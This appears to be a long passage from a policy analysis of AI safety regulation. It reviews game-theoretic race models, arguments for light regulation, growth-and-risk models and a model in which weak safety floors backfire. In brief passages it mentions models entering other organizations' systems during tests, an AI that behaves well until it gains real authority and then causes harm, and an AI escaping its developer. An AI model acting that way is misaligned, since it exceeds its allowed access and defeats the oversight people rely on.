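Adding competitors also raises the probability, from 53 percent with two developers to 81 percent with four, even though Gan divides the danger among them so that extra companies don't add to it simply by existing. A typical aim of economic deregulation is to open markets to new entrants. This is normally good for customers, but it can make the safety problem worse in a race where all the competitors would suffer from a disaster.

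### What one company, or a promise about audits, can achieve

In Gan's calculations, a company that slows down alone still reduces the risk. If one developer cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent instead of speeding up, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit achieves when it binds all three. But the company that slows down loses most of its chance of winning the market, so Gan expects a voluntary pledge on speed to collapse.

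The White House Accord of September 2026, which commits its signatories to controls and audits without penalties, does not mention speed. Each developer can still choose its own research share and gains as much as before from raising it. Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race. Writing its four layers into law would make them compulsory but would not change this incentive.

Audits could still lower the risk by making developers do more safety work. Gan tests this by requiring every developer to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, five times the baseline. The probability of catastrophe in the race falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. It doesn't fall further partly because developers respond to the lower danger by raising the share they spend on research from 50 to 75 percent. That leaves no computing power for customers, which no real company could keep up for long. Adding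 a common rule on research to the safety requirement lowers the probability to 4.1 percent. Most of that reduction comes from the research rule, which alone lowers the probability to 5.8 percent.

A fall of more than 20 percentage points would be a very large improvement for a safety rule to achieve, so Gan's result is not a reason to dismiss audits. The model also cannot be used to measure how well an audit works, because it contains no faults for an auditor to find. It shows only that better safety work and slower development are different things, and that a government that wants both must require each of them.

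One way to end the race without limiting anyone's speed is for every developer to immediately publish everything it learns about making models more capable. Nobody could then get ahead, and each would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case. A company that published late or withheld some findings would regain an advantage, and foreign rivals would read everything too.

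### Where the numbers come from

Four of the inputs to Gan's scenario come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The example has three frontier companies and a takeoff that, at full speed, lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40 percent. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) Cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.51, a drop of a little under two-thirds. These figures are the group's judgments and are not based on data.

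Gan then uses the 40 percent figure to estimate how productive safety research is, treating the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. Gan therefore assumes that delay helps. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra months, developers in the model would not slow down, whether they were racing or following the common rule. Anyone who doubts that safety research can use the time has good reason to reject the whole result.

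The speed of the race is also an assumption. Gan supposes that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then chooses the value of κ that makes this their best choice. The exercise shows that if developers race that hard despite a 75 percent danger, something like a prize for being early must be driving them, because impatience and the neglect of harm to rivals account for less than a tenth of the hurdle.

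Restraint reduces the risk by less when racing is less dangerous. If the race carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, though these do not assume a full-speed takeoff. When the full-speed figure is below about 12 percent, the developers race even without a prize, because impatience and disregard for harm to rivals are enough to push them past the 50 percent share. Developers go faster when the danger is lower, so a modest risk is no reason to expect restraint.

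Westover (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Project's 40 percent figure on the group's own blog. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on loose judgment while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might carry on as before with official approval. Westover also compares the policy to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. If Westover is right, a real safety-case regime would achieve much less than the one in the worked example.

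*Plan A*, which sets out the group's preferred policy, calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research, according to Semafor. Rodriguez and Cox report that the group gives something like this a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does.

### Can a large enough danger stop the race by itself?

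In Gan's model, developers choose a speed once and keep to it, but real companies watch each other and change course. A frightening enough danger might therefore slow them down without government intervention. Two recent models produce opposite results on whether this would happen.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change their speed of AI development at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and society's preparations. It rises at a constant speed g, a fraction of the companies' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could end both companies' profits, and the risk can grow as the company moves further above the threshold. A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and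 shrink at a rate β as its rival's capability rises.

What happens depends on the "effective hazard", a single number that summarizes how dangerous it is to race from the threshold onward:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing course alone, and permanent pacing at the speed of the safety threshold is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
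- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

If g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The factor (1 − g) is how much faster a company can advance than safety improves, so faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs and makes restraint easier to sustain.

High danger can stop the race because only the leading company creates it. If the leader slows to the pace at which the threshold moves, it removes the danger until its rival catches up, whatever the rival does. When the danger is high enough, this period of safety is worth more to the leader than the lead it gives up. But if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up takes too long, and the leader may keep racing.

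In the middle range, both companies would be better off pacing, but they can get stuck in a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to keep the race going, but a modest penalty for racing would reverse the leader's decision.

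In the low range, racing keeps the companies above the safety threshold forever, so a disaster becomes almost certain in the long run, however small the hazard at any one time. The companies accept this because they care less about distant profits than about near ones. They also prefer the race to joint pacing, so they would not ask for a common rule. The case for regulation in this range has to rest entirely on the harm to the public, which Fudenberg and Koh leave out of the companies' calculations.

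Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two rivals, which Tan thinks of mainly as the United States and China, are about to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all the mental work humans can. The first to deploy takes the whole prize if the system is safe. If it is not, both suffer the same catastrophe. Write p for the probability that the system is safe, V for the prize, D for the cost of the catastrophe to each side and I for the cost of deploying. The payoffs are

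leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: −(1 − p)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival compares leading with following. Suppose V is 60, D is 100, I is 10 and p is one half. The leader expects −30 and the follower −50, so each would rather lead, although both would have zero if neither deployed. If D rises to 1,000, the leader expects −480 and the follower −500, so leading is still better by 20.

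Rivals deploy despite expecting a loss when the prize falls within a range that Tan calls the "suicide region". In this example, the region runs from 20 to 120 when D is 100, and from 20 to 1,020 when D is 1,000. A worse catastrophe widens the region without making anyone more cautious. For the same reason, Tan expects little to change after a smaller disaster that serves as a warning.

A worse potential catastrophe can even give companies more reason to go first, if each trusts its own system more than its rival's. A company that thinks its own system is 60 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 50 percent would calculate that going first reduces the expected harm by a tenth of D, the harm from a catastrophe. Tan points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their companies' work in roughly this way. A common safety standard would weaken the excuse by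 narrowing the real difference in safety between the companies' systems.

### What divides the two models

The models differ mainly in what happens if one side holds back. Tan compares leading with following and assumes that the rival is ready to deploy and will do so, which means waiting protects no one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that slows down reduces the danger directly, and its rival may then slow down too. Tan also discusses a recent model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the period before a race starts, in which restraint is stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first.

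The prize also differs. In Tan's version, the winner takes everything in one step, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies earn profits continuously and stay in business even if they fall behind. Fudenberg and Koh's version seems closer to the present market, where several developers release new models every few months and sell to many of the same customers. Tan's would fit a final stage in which one system gave its owner lasting control over everyone else. Such a stage may never come, but people who expect it still have a reason to race now.

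Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range, pacing can fail if companies learn about each other's internal models only when those models go on sale. With g at one half, a company that secretly works at full speed for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten this delay. A government might therefore slow a race just by requiring companies to disclose what they have built, as long as the rule covered models in internal use.

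In Tan's model, monitoring eases the race only while it shows that the rival is far from deploying. A side that learns its rival is nearly ready may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore wants to change what the winner and loser receive. Under one proposal, a developer would deposit money before deployment and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. This avoids having to collect damages after a disaster, but the ideal deposit is 2D, where D is the loss each side would suffer in a catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit that much if the catastrophe were the end of the world, but argues that smaller sums would still help.

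The other proposal is to share the prize. In the example with D at 100, the follower would need about 45 percent of the value of a safe system to reduce the pressure to deploy early to the level that is best for both sides together. Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to agree to that, though a government could impose something milder on companies within its own borders. Gan's figures also suggest that the prize matters more than the neglected harm when the danger is very high. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent if being early no longer helped a developer win the market, but only to 33 percent if each developer instead counted all the danger that its own research creates for the industry.

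All of these models assume that companies know how dangerous their systems are. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a company that correctly estimated the effective hazard at 1.2 would have reason to slow down, but one that mistakenly estimated it at 0.4 would race. Companies in a race have little time to check and a strong financial incentive to accept the lower figure. Compulsory testing could therefore reduce the risk even without limiting the speed of development, if the tests were good enough to correct the mistake and the companies believed the results.

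## The case that light regulation is as safe or safer

Most people who argue for light regulation accept that AI can do serious harm, and few of them want no rules at all. But they doubt that binding duties on developers would reduce the harm, and some think such duties would increase it.

*No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, says the risks can be balanced without shutting down innovation. Londoño's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), also from Cato, says a federal AI law could help consumers and industry, provided it replaces the state laws. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written after the midterms, Londoño would accept a federal law on catastrophic risk if it set a clear threshold and gave a judge a role, which would limit arbitrary action by officials. *Trump AI framework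 puts ball in Congress’s court* (2026), a Colorado Politics opinion piece backing the White House framework, says Congress should regulate uses of AI and not the underlying technology, but it also expects developers of the most advanced models to test them and maintain security plans.

Much of the case for light regulation is compatible with a disclosure law like California's. People disagree more sharply about stronger measures, such as requiring government approval before release or limiting the pace of research.

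### Accidents are bad for business

A company whose product hurts people can lose customers and investors, so it has its own reasons to be careful. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars to make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads the industry in safety. Cruise expanded faster, had worse safety results and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes. Tesla is a less clear example, since it has also been aggressive and the essay leaves open how that will affect the company.

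This is decent evidence that carelessness can hurt a company's business, but Cruise fell behind largely because regulators revoked its license. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the constant threat of revocation with restraining the other companies. No American official clearly has comparable legal authority over a frontier developer. The essay also lists industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking. It concludes that market forces will often be enough and that regulation should address safety where they are not.

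Customers can punish a company only for accidents they know about and can trace to it. A car crash is easy to trace, while researchers still argue about what harm social media has done. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that AI incidents may go unreported. It cites a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal, both of which came to light only later.

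Catastrophes add the problem of externalities, which the legal scholar Kolt (2024) also raises. A company can lose no more than it is worth, however many people it hurts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation if the company had also destroyed civilization. The commercial incentive to avoid accidents is therefore weakest for catastrophes, which matter most here. Even for smaller accidents, that incentive would look doubtful if a developer had a serious, well-publicized accident and kept its customers and investors. Airlines and nuclear power have a longer record on this than AI does.

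### Early rules can freeze bad practice

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who supplied much of the theory behind light regulation, argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that taking risks makes life safer because people learn from their errors. He contrasted this with "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything until they know it is safe. A ban can also replace a familiar danger with an unfamiliar one. In an example summarized by Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political thought, banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead manufacturers to adopt a substitute they know much less about. Safety rules also cost money, and poorer people are less able to protect themselves. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* therefore argues that every safety rule should save more people than it kills.

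AI practice is still immature, so a legislature could easily write today's mistakes into law. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that treats every decision as either fully automated or not. A company that designs its system to pass doubtful cases to a person may face the same duties as one with no oversight, so it has less reason to build the safer system. They also describe a law that labels all of insurance "high-risk", which would treat software that reads scanned forms like software that decides claims.

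Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has long called for "permissionless innovation", meaning that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show a serious danger. In *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026), he and Nicholas Thielman write that the proposed ban contains some of the most radical interventions in the history of American legislation. An earlier R Street study (2023) gives professional bodies and nongovernmental groups an essential role in setting norms, pointing out risks and coordinating responses, so developers would not be left entirely to themselves.

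Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, an exception that matters a great deal for AI. Ten years before the book, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had said that when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Wildavsky applied this exception sparingly. After the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, he wrote a letter, *Trial Without Error*, denying that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". But his theory supports light regulation of frontier AI only if people could recover from its worst accidents, which the two sides dispute.

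The argument is also stronger against some rules than others. A statute that prescribes a particular test will become outdated. California's law lets each developer write its own safety framework, so it locks few specific practices into law. Compulsory incident reports could even speed up trial and error by letting every developer learn from one developer's mistake. The Colorado Politics piece suggests a similar compromise: Congress would set lasting principles, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, would develop and update the tests.

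Wildavsky's approach depends on people correcting the errors they find. If developers released several generations of models with the same known fault, freedom to experiment would no longer be a good reason to leave them alone.

### Defenses in the wider world

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Much of their argument is about misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a thief, so email filters and secure browsers protect people better than restrictions on the model. DNA suppliers can also screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether or not a customer used AI.

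Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to accidents. An organization using an AI system can give it access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible and install a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a safety limit. Organizations also give AI systems more responsibility gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they argue, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

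Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting the number of people who have powerful AI, for instance through licenses or bans on open-weight models. If most applications run on a few models, one weakness can expose all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees have the access needed for some kinds of safety research. In May 2026, they added in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that nuclear controls worked partly because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They estimate that restricting access would delay the spread of powerful AI by a few months at most, and that a longer delay would require ever greater government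 control over what companies and researchers publish.

They would still require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They also support safety rules for particular sectors, and they think voluntary testing before release could help if officials did it well, because it would give defenders more time to prepare.

Narayanan and Kapoor's second essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is not a normal technology. By their account, he argues that AI models develop abilities that even their makers do not expect, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Thompson's point is a serious problem for resilience, since a hospital cannot easily prepare for an ability that nobody predicted.

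Resilience also needs money and competent government. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies need better defenses, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the federal response has been underwhelming. A country that rejects controls on developers in favor of resilience, and then fails to pay for resilience, has neither. And gradual trust protects people only if a system stays within the access it has been given. In the incidents that preceded the White House Accord, models entered other organizations' systems during tests, before any customer had decided to trust them. Better security at those organizations might have kept the models out, though, which is a point in favor of resilience.

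Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis. They also concede that some of the measures they recommend, such as encouraging open releases, could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they want governments to be ready to change policy.

Two developments would be strong evidence against the case for light regulation. The first is an AI system that behaves well through a long series of increasingly important tasks, then causes serious harm once it has real authority. Proponents of light regulation regard deception by models as an engineering problem, and that would suggest the engineering had failed. The second is a run of successful attacks on hospitals and utilities that already use the best AI tools for defense.

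### Rules can protect the companies they target

Large companies can afford lawyers and lobbyists, and they can spread the cost of compliance over more sales than a start-up can. They may also influence the regulator until it serves the industry instead of the public, which economists call regulatory capture. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments tend to protect small, well-organized groups at everyone else's expense. It predicts that this will produce many costly rules on misuse, and says that governments have little interest in regulating misalignment at all.

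Government powers meant to make AI safer can also deter people who would build better systems. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) makes this objection to a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The bill would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before deploying them, and would let the department nationalize the technology if it thought certain disasters likely enough. The article predicts that fewer people will work on frontier AI if the government can take any company whose product is too good.

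Regulatory capture is a real danger, but companies can use the same influence to weaken a rule or stop it from passing, as with the audit requirement dropped in New York. Leaving developers unregulated does not remove that influence, and it gives them what a captured regulator might have given them. The risk of capture is a better argument for designing regulation carefully than for having none. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest having several regulators instead of one, and the state laws already exempt smaller companies from the heavier duties.

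It is also unclear whether having fewer competitors makes a catastrophic accident more likely. In Gan's model, extra competitors raise the risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that companies can expect to gain from building artificial general intelligence until the market reaches a critical size, beyond which they race even though they expect to lose on average. Consolidation is one policy that can improve outcomes in some versions of their model. A concentrated market can still be bad for customers and for democracy, and it makes society depend more on each AI model. But someone who opposes entrenchment for safety reasons has to show that this dependence is worse than a larger race.

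The state laws offer a partial test of whether compliance costs entrench large companies. If costs do have this effect, smaller developers will likely start selling their companies or leaving the frontier as the duties take effect. If new companies keep reaching the frontier, rules of this strength are probably not much of a barrier.

### Development could move, or China could take the lead

Abiri quotes three statements as examples of the argument that safety rules endanger national security. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The next month, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google said that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

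Strict rules might drive developers to places with weaker ones, or they might slow American developers until Chinese ones overtake them. Either would reduce safety if the new leader were less careful. The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* makes both arguments against state laws. It notes that in December 2025, Chinese researchers had more papers than Americans at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, for the first time. Five years earlier, Americans had led by nearly five to one. But it accepts that AI could cause an existential crisis if people mismanage it, and it calls for a coherent national policy.

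Some people who think AI is extremely dangerous also accept the China argument. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but says their policy conclusions may be right. It argues that if AI is exceptionally powerful, it is especially important not to slow down defensive work while adversaries speed up offensive work.

The relocation claim is the weaker of the two. The European and state laws apply based on where the users are, so a company could escape them only by giving up the customers there. OpenAI's chief executive suggested in May 2023 that the company might leave the European Union over its AI rules, but it stayed. The Stanford Review also weakens its own warning by saying that companies cannot easily move the data centers they have already built in Virginia. They could still build the next ones elsewhere.

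The claim about China is harder to dismiss, but its strength depends on how long a rule delays development. Publishing a safety framework might take a few weeks of staff time, while the common rule in Gan's model would delay development by years. Abiri replies that technological leads disappear too quickly to justify giving up safety. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by the research organization RAND, Jackson (2026) goes further, treating resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive national strategy.

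Narayanan and Kapoor, who otherwise favor light regulation, doubt that countries have much to gain from lax rules on the use of AI, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no equivalent race in nuclear power, where fear of accidents produced a backlash that held the industry back in many countries. This comparison works well for an AI system that shuts down a power grid but badly for loss of control, because an AI system that escaped its developer might not stay in one country.

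If California's law doesn't cause any major developer to move abroad or help Chinese companies gain ground, the argument fails for similarly strict rules. It could still hold for a long compulsory pause.

### Faster growth might reduce the risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue against slowing down. They point out that the world already contains dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons. Standing still is therefore not safe, because even a small risk adds up over time if it never falls.

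Write A for the level of technology and δ(A) for the hazard rate at that level. The cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (speed of progress at A) dA

A society that moves through a dangerous range of technology twice as fast accumulates half as much hazard there. As growth makes a society richer, it also has more to lose, and it can spend more on protection because fewer of its other needs are urgent. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard first rises with technology and then falls as the government gives up more consumption for safety. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution.

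In the paper's illustration, the economy grows by 2 percent a year, the present hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.011 and raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The 2025 version of the paper concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. *AI acceleration*, from the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, drew a much stronger conclusion from the earlier version, that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all".

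The model does not support that conclusion. In the model, all technology speeds up together, including vaccines and other defenses, while removing safety rules from AI developers would speed up AI in particular. The result also changes if most of the danger is step hazard rather than state hazard. Speed then makes no difference if doubling the pace doubles the hazard per month, because the dangerous period lasts half as long, but going faster is worse if the hazard more than doubles. A good policy response can offset some of this, since faster development gives a government more reason to spend on safety.

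Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. In it, safety improves with time, however fast technology advances, and the hazard is A ÷ (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If A grows as the square root of (1 + t), the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If A grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Gan's model is closer to this example because safety researchers in it keep learning during a delay. Whether growth reduces the risk from AI therefore depends largely on whether safety comes from wealth and better technology or from more time for research.

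Another economist, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth. Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year. In Jones's model, people should keep using it until a year of life is worth

growth rate ÷ yearly hazard

times a person's yearly consumption. In the United States a year of life is now worth about six times consumption. The table shows how sensitive the answer is.

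| Yearly hazard | Value of extra consumption | Best length of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Falls slowly as people get richer | 40 years | 33% |
| 1% | Falls faster | 4.5 years | 4% |
| 2% | Either | None | 0% |

Jones acknowledges that the hazard figures are made up. The results mostly favor caution, and the main exception is AI that helps people live much longer, because longer lives can offset the risk of deaths. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that models of this kind treat stopping as perfectly safe.

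The growth argument is also awkward for supporters of deregulation. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth reduces risk partly by bringing severe regulation sooner, and they state that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. Governments may not respond as well as the model assumes. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), warn that a lack of coordination could prevent the shift toward safety, or that an AI system's values could become fixed before anyone recognizes the danger. An Australian Treasury paper (2026) expects markets and governments to underinvest in preventing extinction because much of the benefit goes to other countries and future generations. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that richer societies tend to value safety more, and treats this as a reason to consider putting safety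 ahead of faster growth now.

If the growth argument is right, governments and developers should devote a larger share of their resources to safety as they get richer. If AI revenue booms and that share doesn't rise, faster growth would be bringing the danger sooner without the added protection.

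## The case that badly placed rules are worse than none

If where rules are placed matters more than how many there are, a country could pass its first AI safety law and end up with less safe AI.

The main formal argument for this view is *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). It reached a wide audience in July 2026, when the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published it and Gizmodo covered it in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026). That headline is broader than the result, because in the paper's formal model the harm comes from weak rules that fall mainly on companies that adapt AI models for particular uses. A rule on the developer alone never lowers safety in the model, however weak it is.

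### How a safety floor can lower safety

In the theory, a developer builds a general-purpose model and makes it safe to some degree. An adapting firm, such as the maker of a medical chatbot, then builds a product on it and can add more safety. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety, called a safety floor, for the developer's model, the finished product or both. The full theory also includes performance, but the effect appears with safety alone.

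Write x for the safety of the developer's model and y for the safety of the finished product. Each unit of safety brings in revenue r, of which the developer gets a share δ. The coefficients c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work for the developer and the adapting firm. Their profits are

developer: δry − c₀x²

adapting firm: (1 − δ)ry − c₁(y − x)²

Costs rise with the square of the effort, so each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

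Suppose revenue is 2 per unit of safety, the firms split it equally, and both cost coefficients are 1. With no rule, the adapting firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as the firm would earn from it. That happens at (1 − δ)r ÷ 2c₁, or 0.5, however much safety the developer has added. The developer also adds 0.5, so the product's safety is 1.0 and each firm earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

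Now the regulator requires the adapting firm to sell a product with safety of at least 0.8, which the product already exceeds. Under this rule, if the developer does no safety work, the adapting firm has to supply the whole 0.8 or leave the market. The developer saves 0.25 in costs and loses only 0.2 in revenue, so it stops its safety work. The adapting firm spends 0.64 and stays in the market because it still makes a profit of 0.16. Safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

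Without the floor, this would lower the developer's profit to 0.5, because the adapting firm would still add only 0.5.

| Rule | Developer adds | Adapting firm adds | Product safety | Developer earns | Adapting firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Product floor of 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Product floor of 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0 |
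| Developer floor of 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Developer floor of 0.55, product floor of 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.7975 | 0.7975 |

Only product floors between 0.75 and 1.0 backfire in this example. Lower floors change nothing, and higher ones raise safety but eliminate the adapting firm's profit, because the developer does just enough to keep it in business. A regulator trying to avoid the harmful range would need to know how safe products would be without the rule, which is hard to measure.

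A modest duty on the developer removes the problem. If the regulator combines the product floor of 0.8 with a developer floor of 0.25, half of what the developer does voluntarily, the developer no longer benefits from cutting back to the minimum. It returns to 0.5, and the product returns to 1.0. The developer's floor must be higher when the product floor is closer to 1.0, but it never has to exceed 0.5.

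### Why both firms may want a rule

With floors of 0.55 on the developer and 1.1 on the product, safety rises and both firms earn more than they did with no rule. The firms could not achieve this by promising each other to contribute 0.55 each, because the adapting firm moves last and would earn 0.80 instead of 0.7975 by dropping back to 0.5. That would leave the developer with 0.7475, less than if it had never made the promise, so it would not make one unless a law made the promise binding. Higher floors of 1.0 and 2.0 would double the product's safety compared with no rule and raise each firm's profit to 1.0.

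Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some technology companies ask for regulation. A less flattering explanation is that large companies can afford to comply with rules that smaller ones may struggle with. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) recalls that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg admitted this when calling for regulation in 2018. Both explanations could be true of the same company. The table gives reason to be suspicious of a developer that wants strict rules only for its customers, since the developer earns most under that arrangement.

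### When the firms settle the price

The example fixes the developer's share of revenue at half, but in the paper the firms can bargain over it after they learn the rule and before either starts work. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 combinations of floors and shares and found that some floors still backfired under each of three standard models of bargaining.

But bargaining shrinks the problem. If the two firms in the example chose the share that maximized their joint profit, they would respond to the floor of 0.8 by giving the developer just under 40 percent. Safety would stay at 1.0, because a developer with a smaller share does less safety work to begin with and so saves less by stopping. Only floors between about 0.88 and 1.0 would still backfire.

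Safety floors do not backfire in a newer model from Tsoy (2026), *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In it, one developer serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. The developer does its safety work first and then negotiates a fee with each firm, and the firms add safety of their own before they compete for customers. A floor below what the firms would reach anyway has no effect. A higher floor never reduces the developer's safety work and may increase it, although a very strict one could lead firms to give up on the developer's AI.

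Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler costs and its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. The assumption that matters most seems to be how the developer gets paid. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate after the developer has finished, over what its work is worth to them. If the developer skimps on safety, its customers have to spend more on it themselves, so they pay a lower fee.

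The backfiring in the worked example disappears if only the payment changes. Suppose the adapting firm collects all the revenue and, after the developer finishes, the firms split that revenue minus the cost of the adapting firm's own safety work. With no rule, the developer contributes 0.5 and the product reaches 1.5. A floor of 1.4 changes nothing, and a floor of 2.0 raises the developer's contribution to 0.67. The costs are the same as before and there is still only one adapting firm, so neither the cost curve nor competition explains the result.

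Tsoy's order of events fits a company that buys access to a finished model. The earlier economic model better fits a long contract in which the firms agree how to divide revenue from products built on models that don't exist yet. Both kinds of deal are plausible. But Tsoy's result also requires customers to recognize good safety work, and a hospital may have no way to tell how carefully a developer tested its model. In that case the fee would not reward the developer's effort with or without a product floor, which strengthens the case for regulating the developer directly. Published test results could help customers judge how careful the testing was.

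Neither paper tests its result against data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) also notes that there is little theory about regulating supply chains in general. The backfiring effect is best treated as a real possibility that depends on the contracts, but the evidence falls well short of showing that weak AI regulation is generally worse than none.

### Which AI rules look like the harmful case

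The worrying combination is a modest duty on companies that use or adapt AI and little or no duty on the developer. The European Union came close to this. According to LawAI, the AI Act originally covered only systems with a specific intended purpose, and legislators added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The enacted law regulates both developers and the companies that use or adapt their models. The duties for general-purpose models began in 2025, and the Commission has proposed delaying those for high-risk uses, so developers may be bound first, which is the safer order under this theory.

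The American state laws on frontier AI bind developers, so they are not the harmful case either. The closest American proposals would regulate only the uses of AI. The White House framework of March 2026 could have had a similar effect by ending the state duties on developers. Developers would then have had no minimum standards to meet, while hospitals and banks using AI would still have had to follow the safety and lending rules of their own industries.

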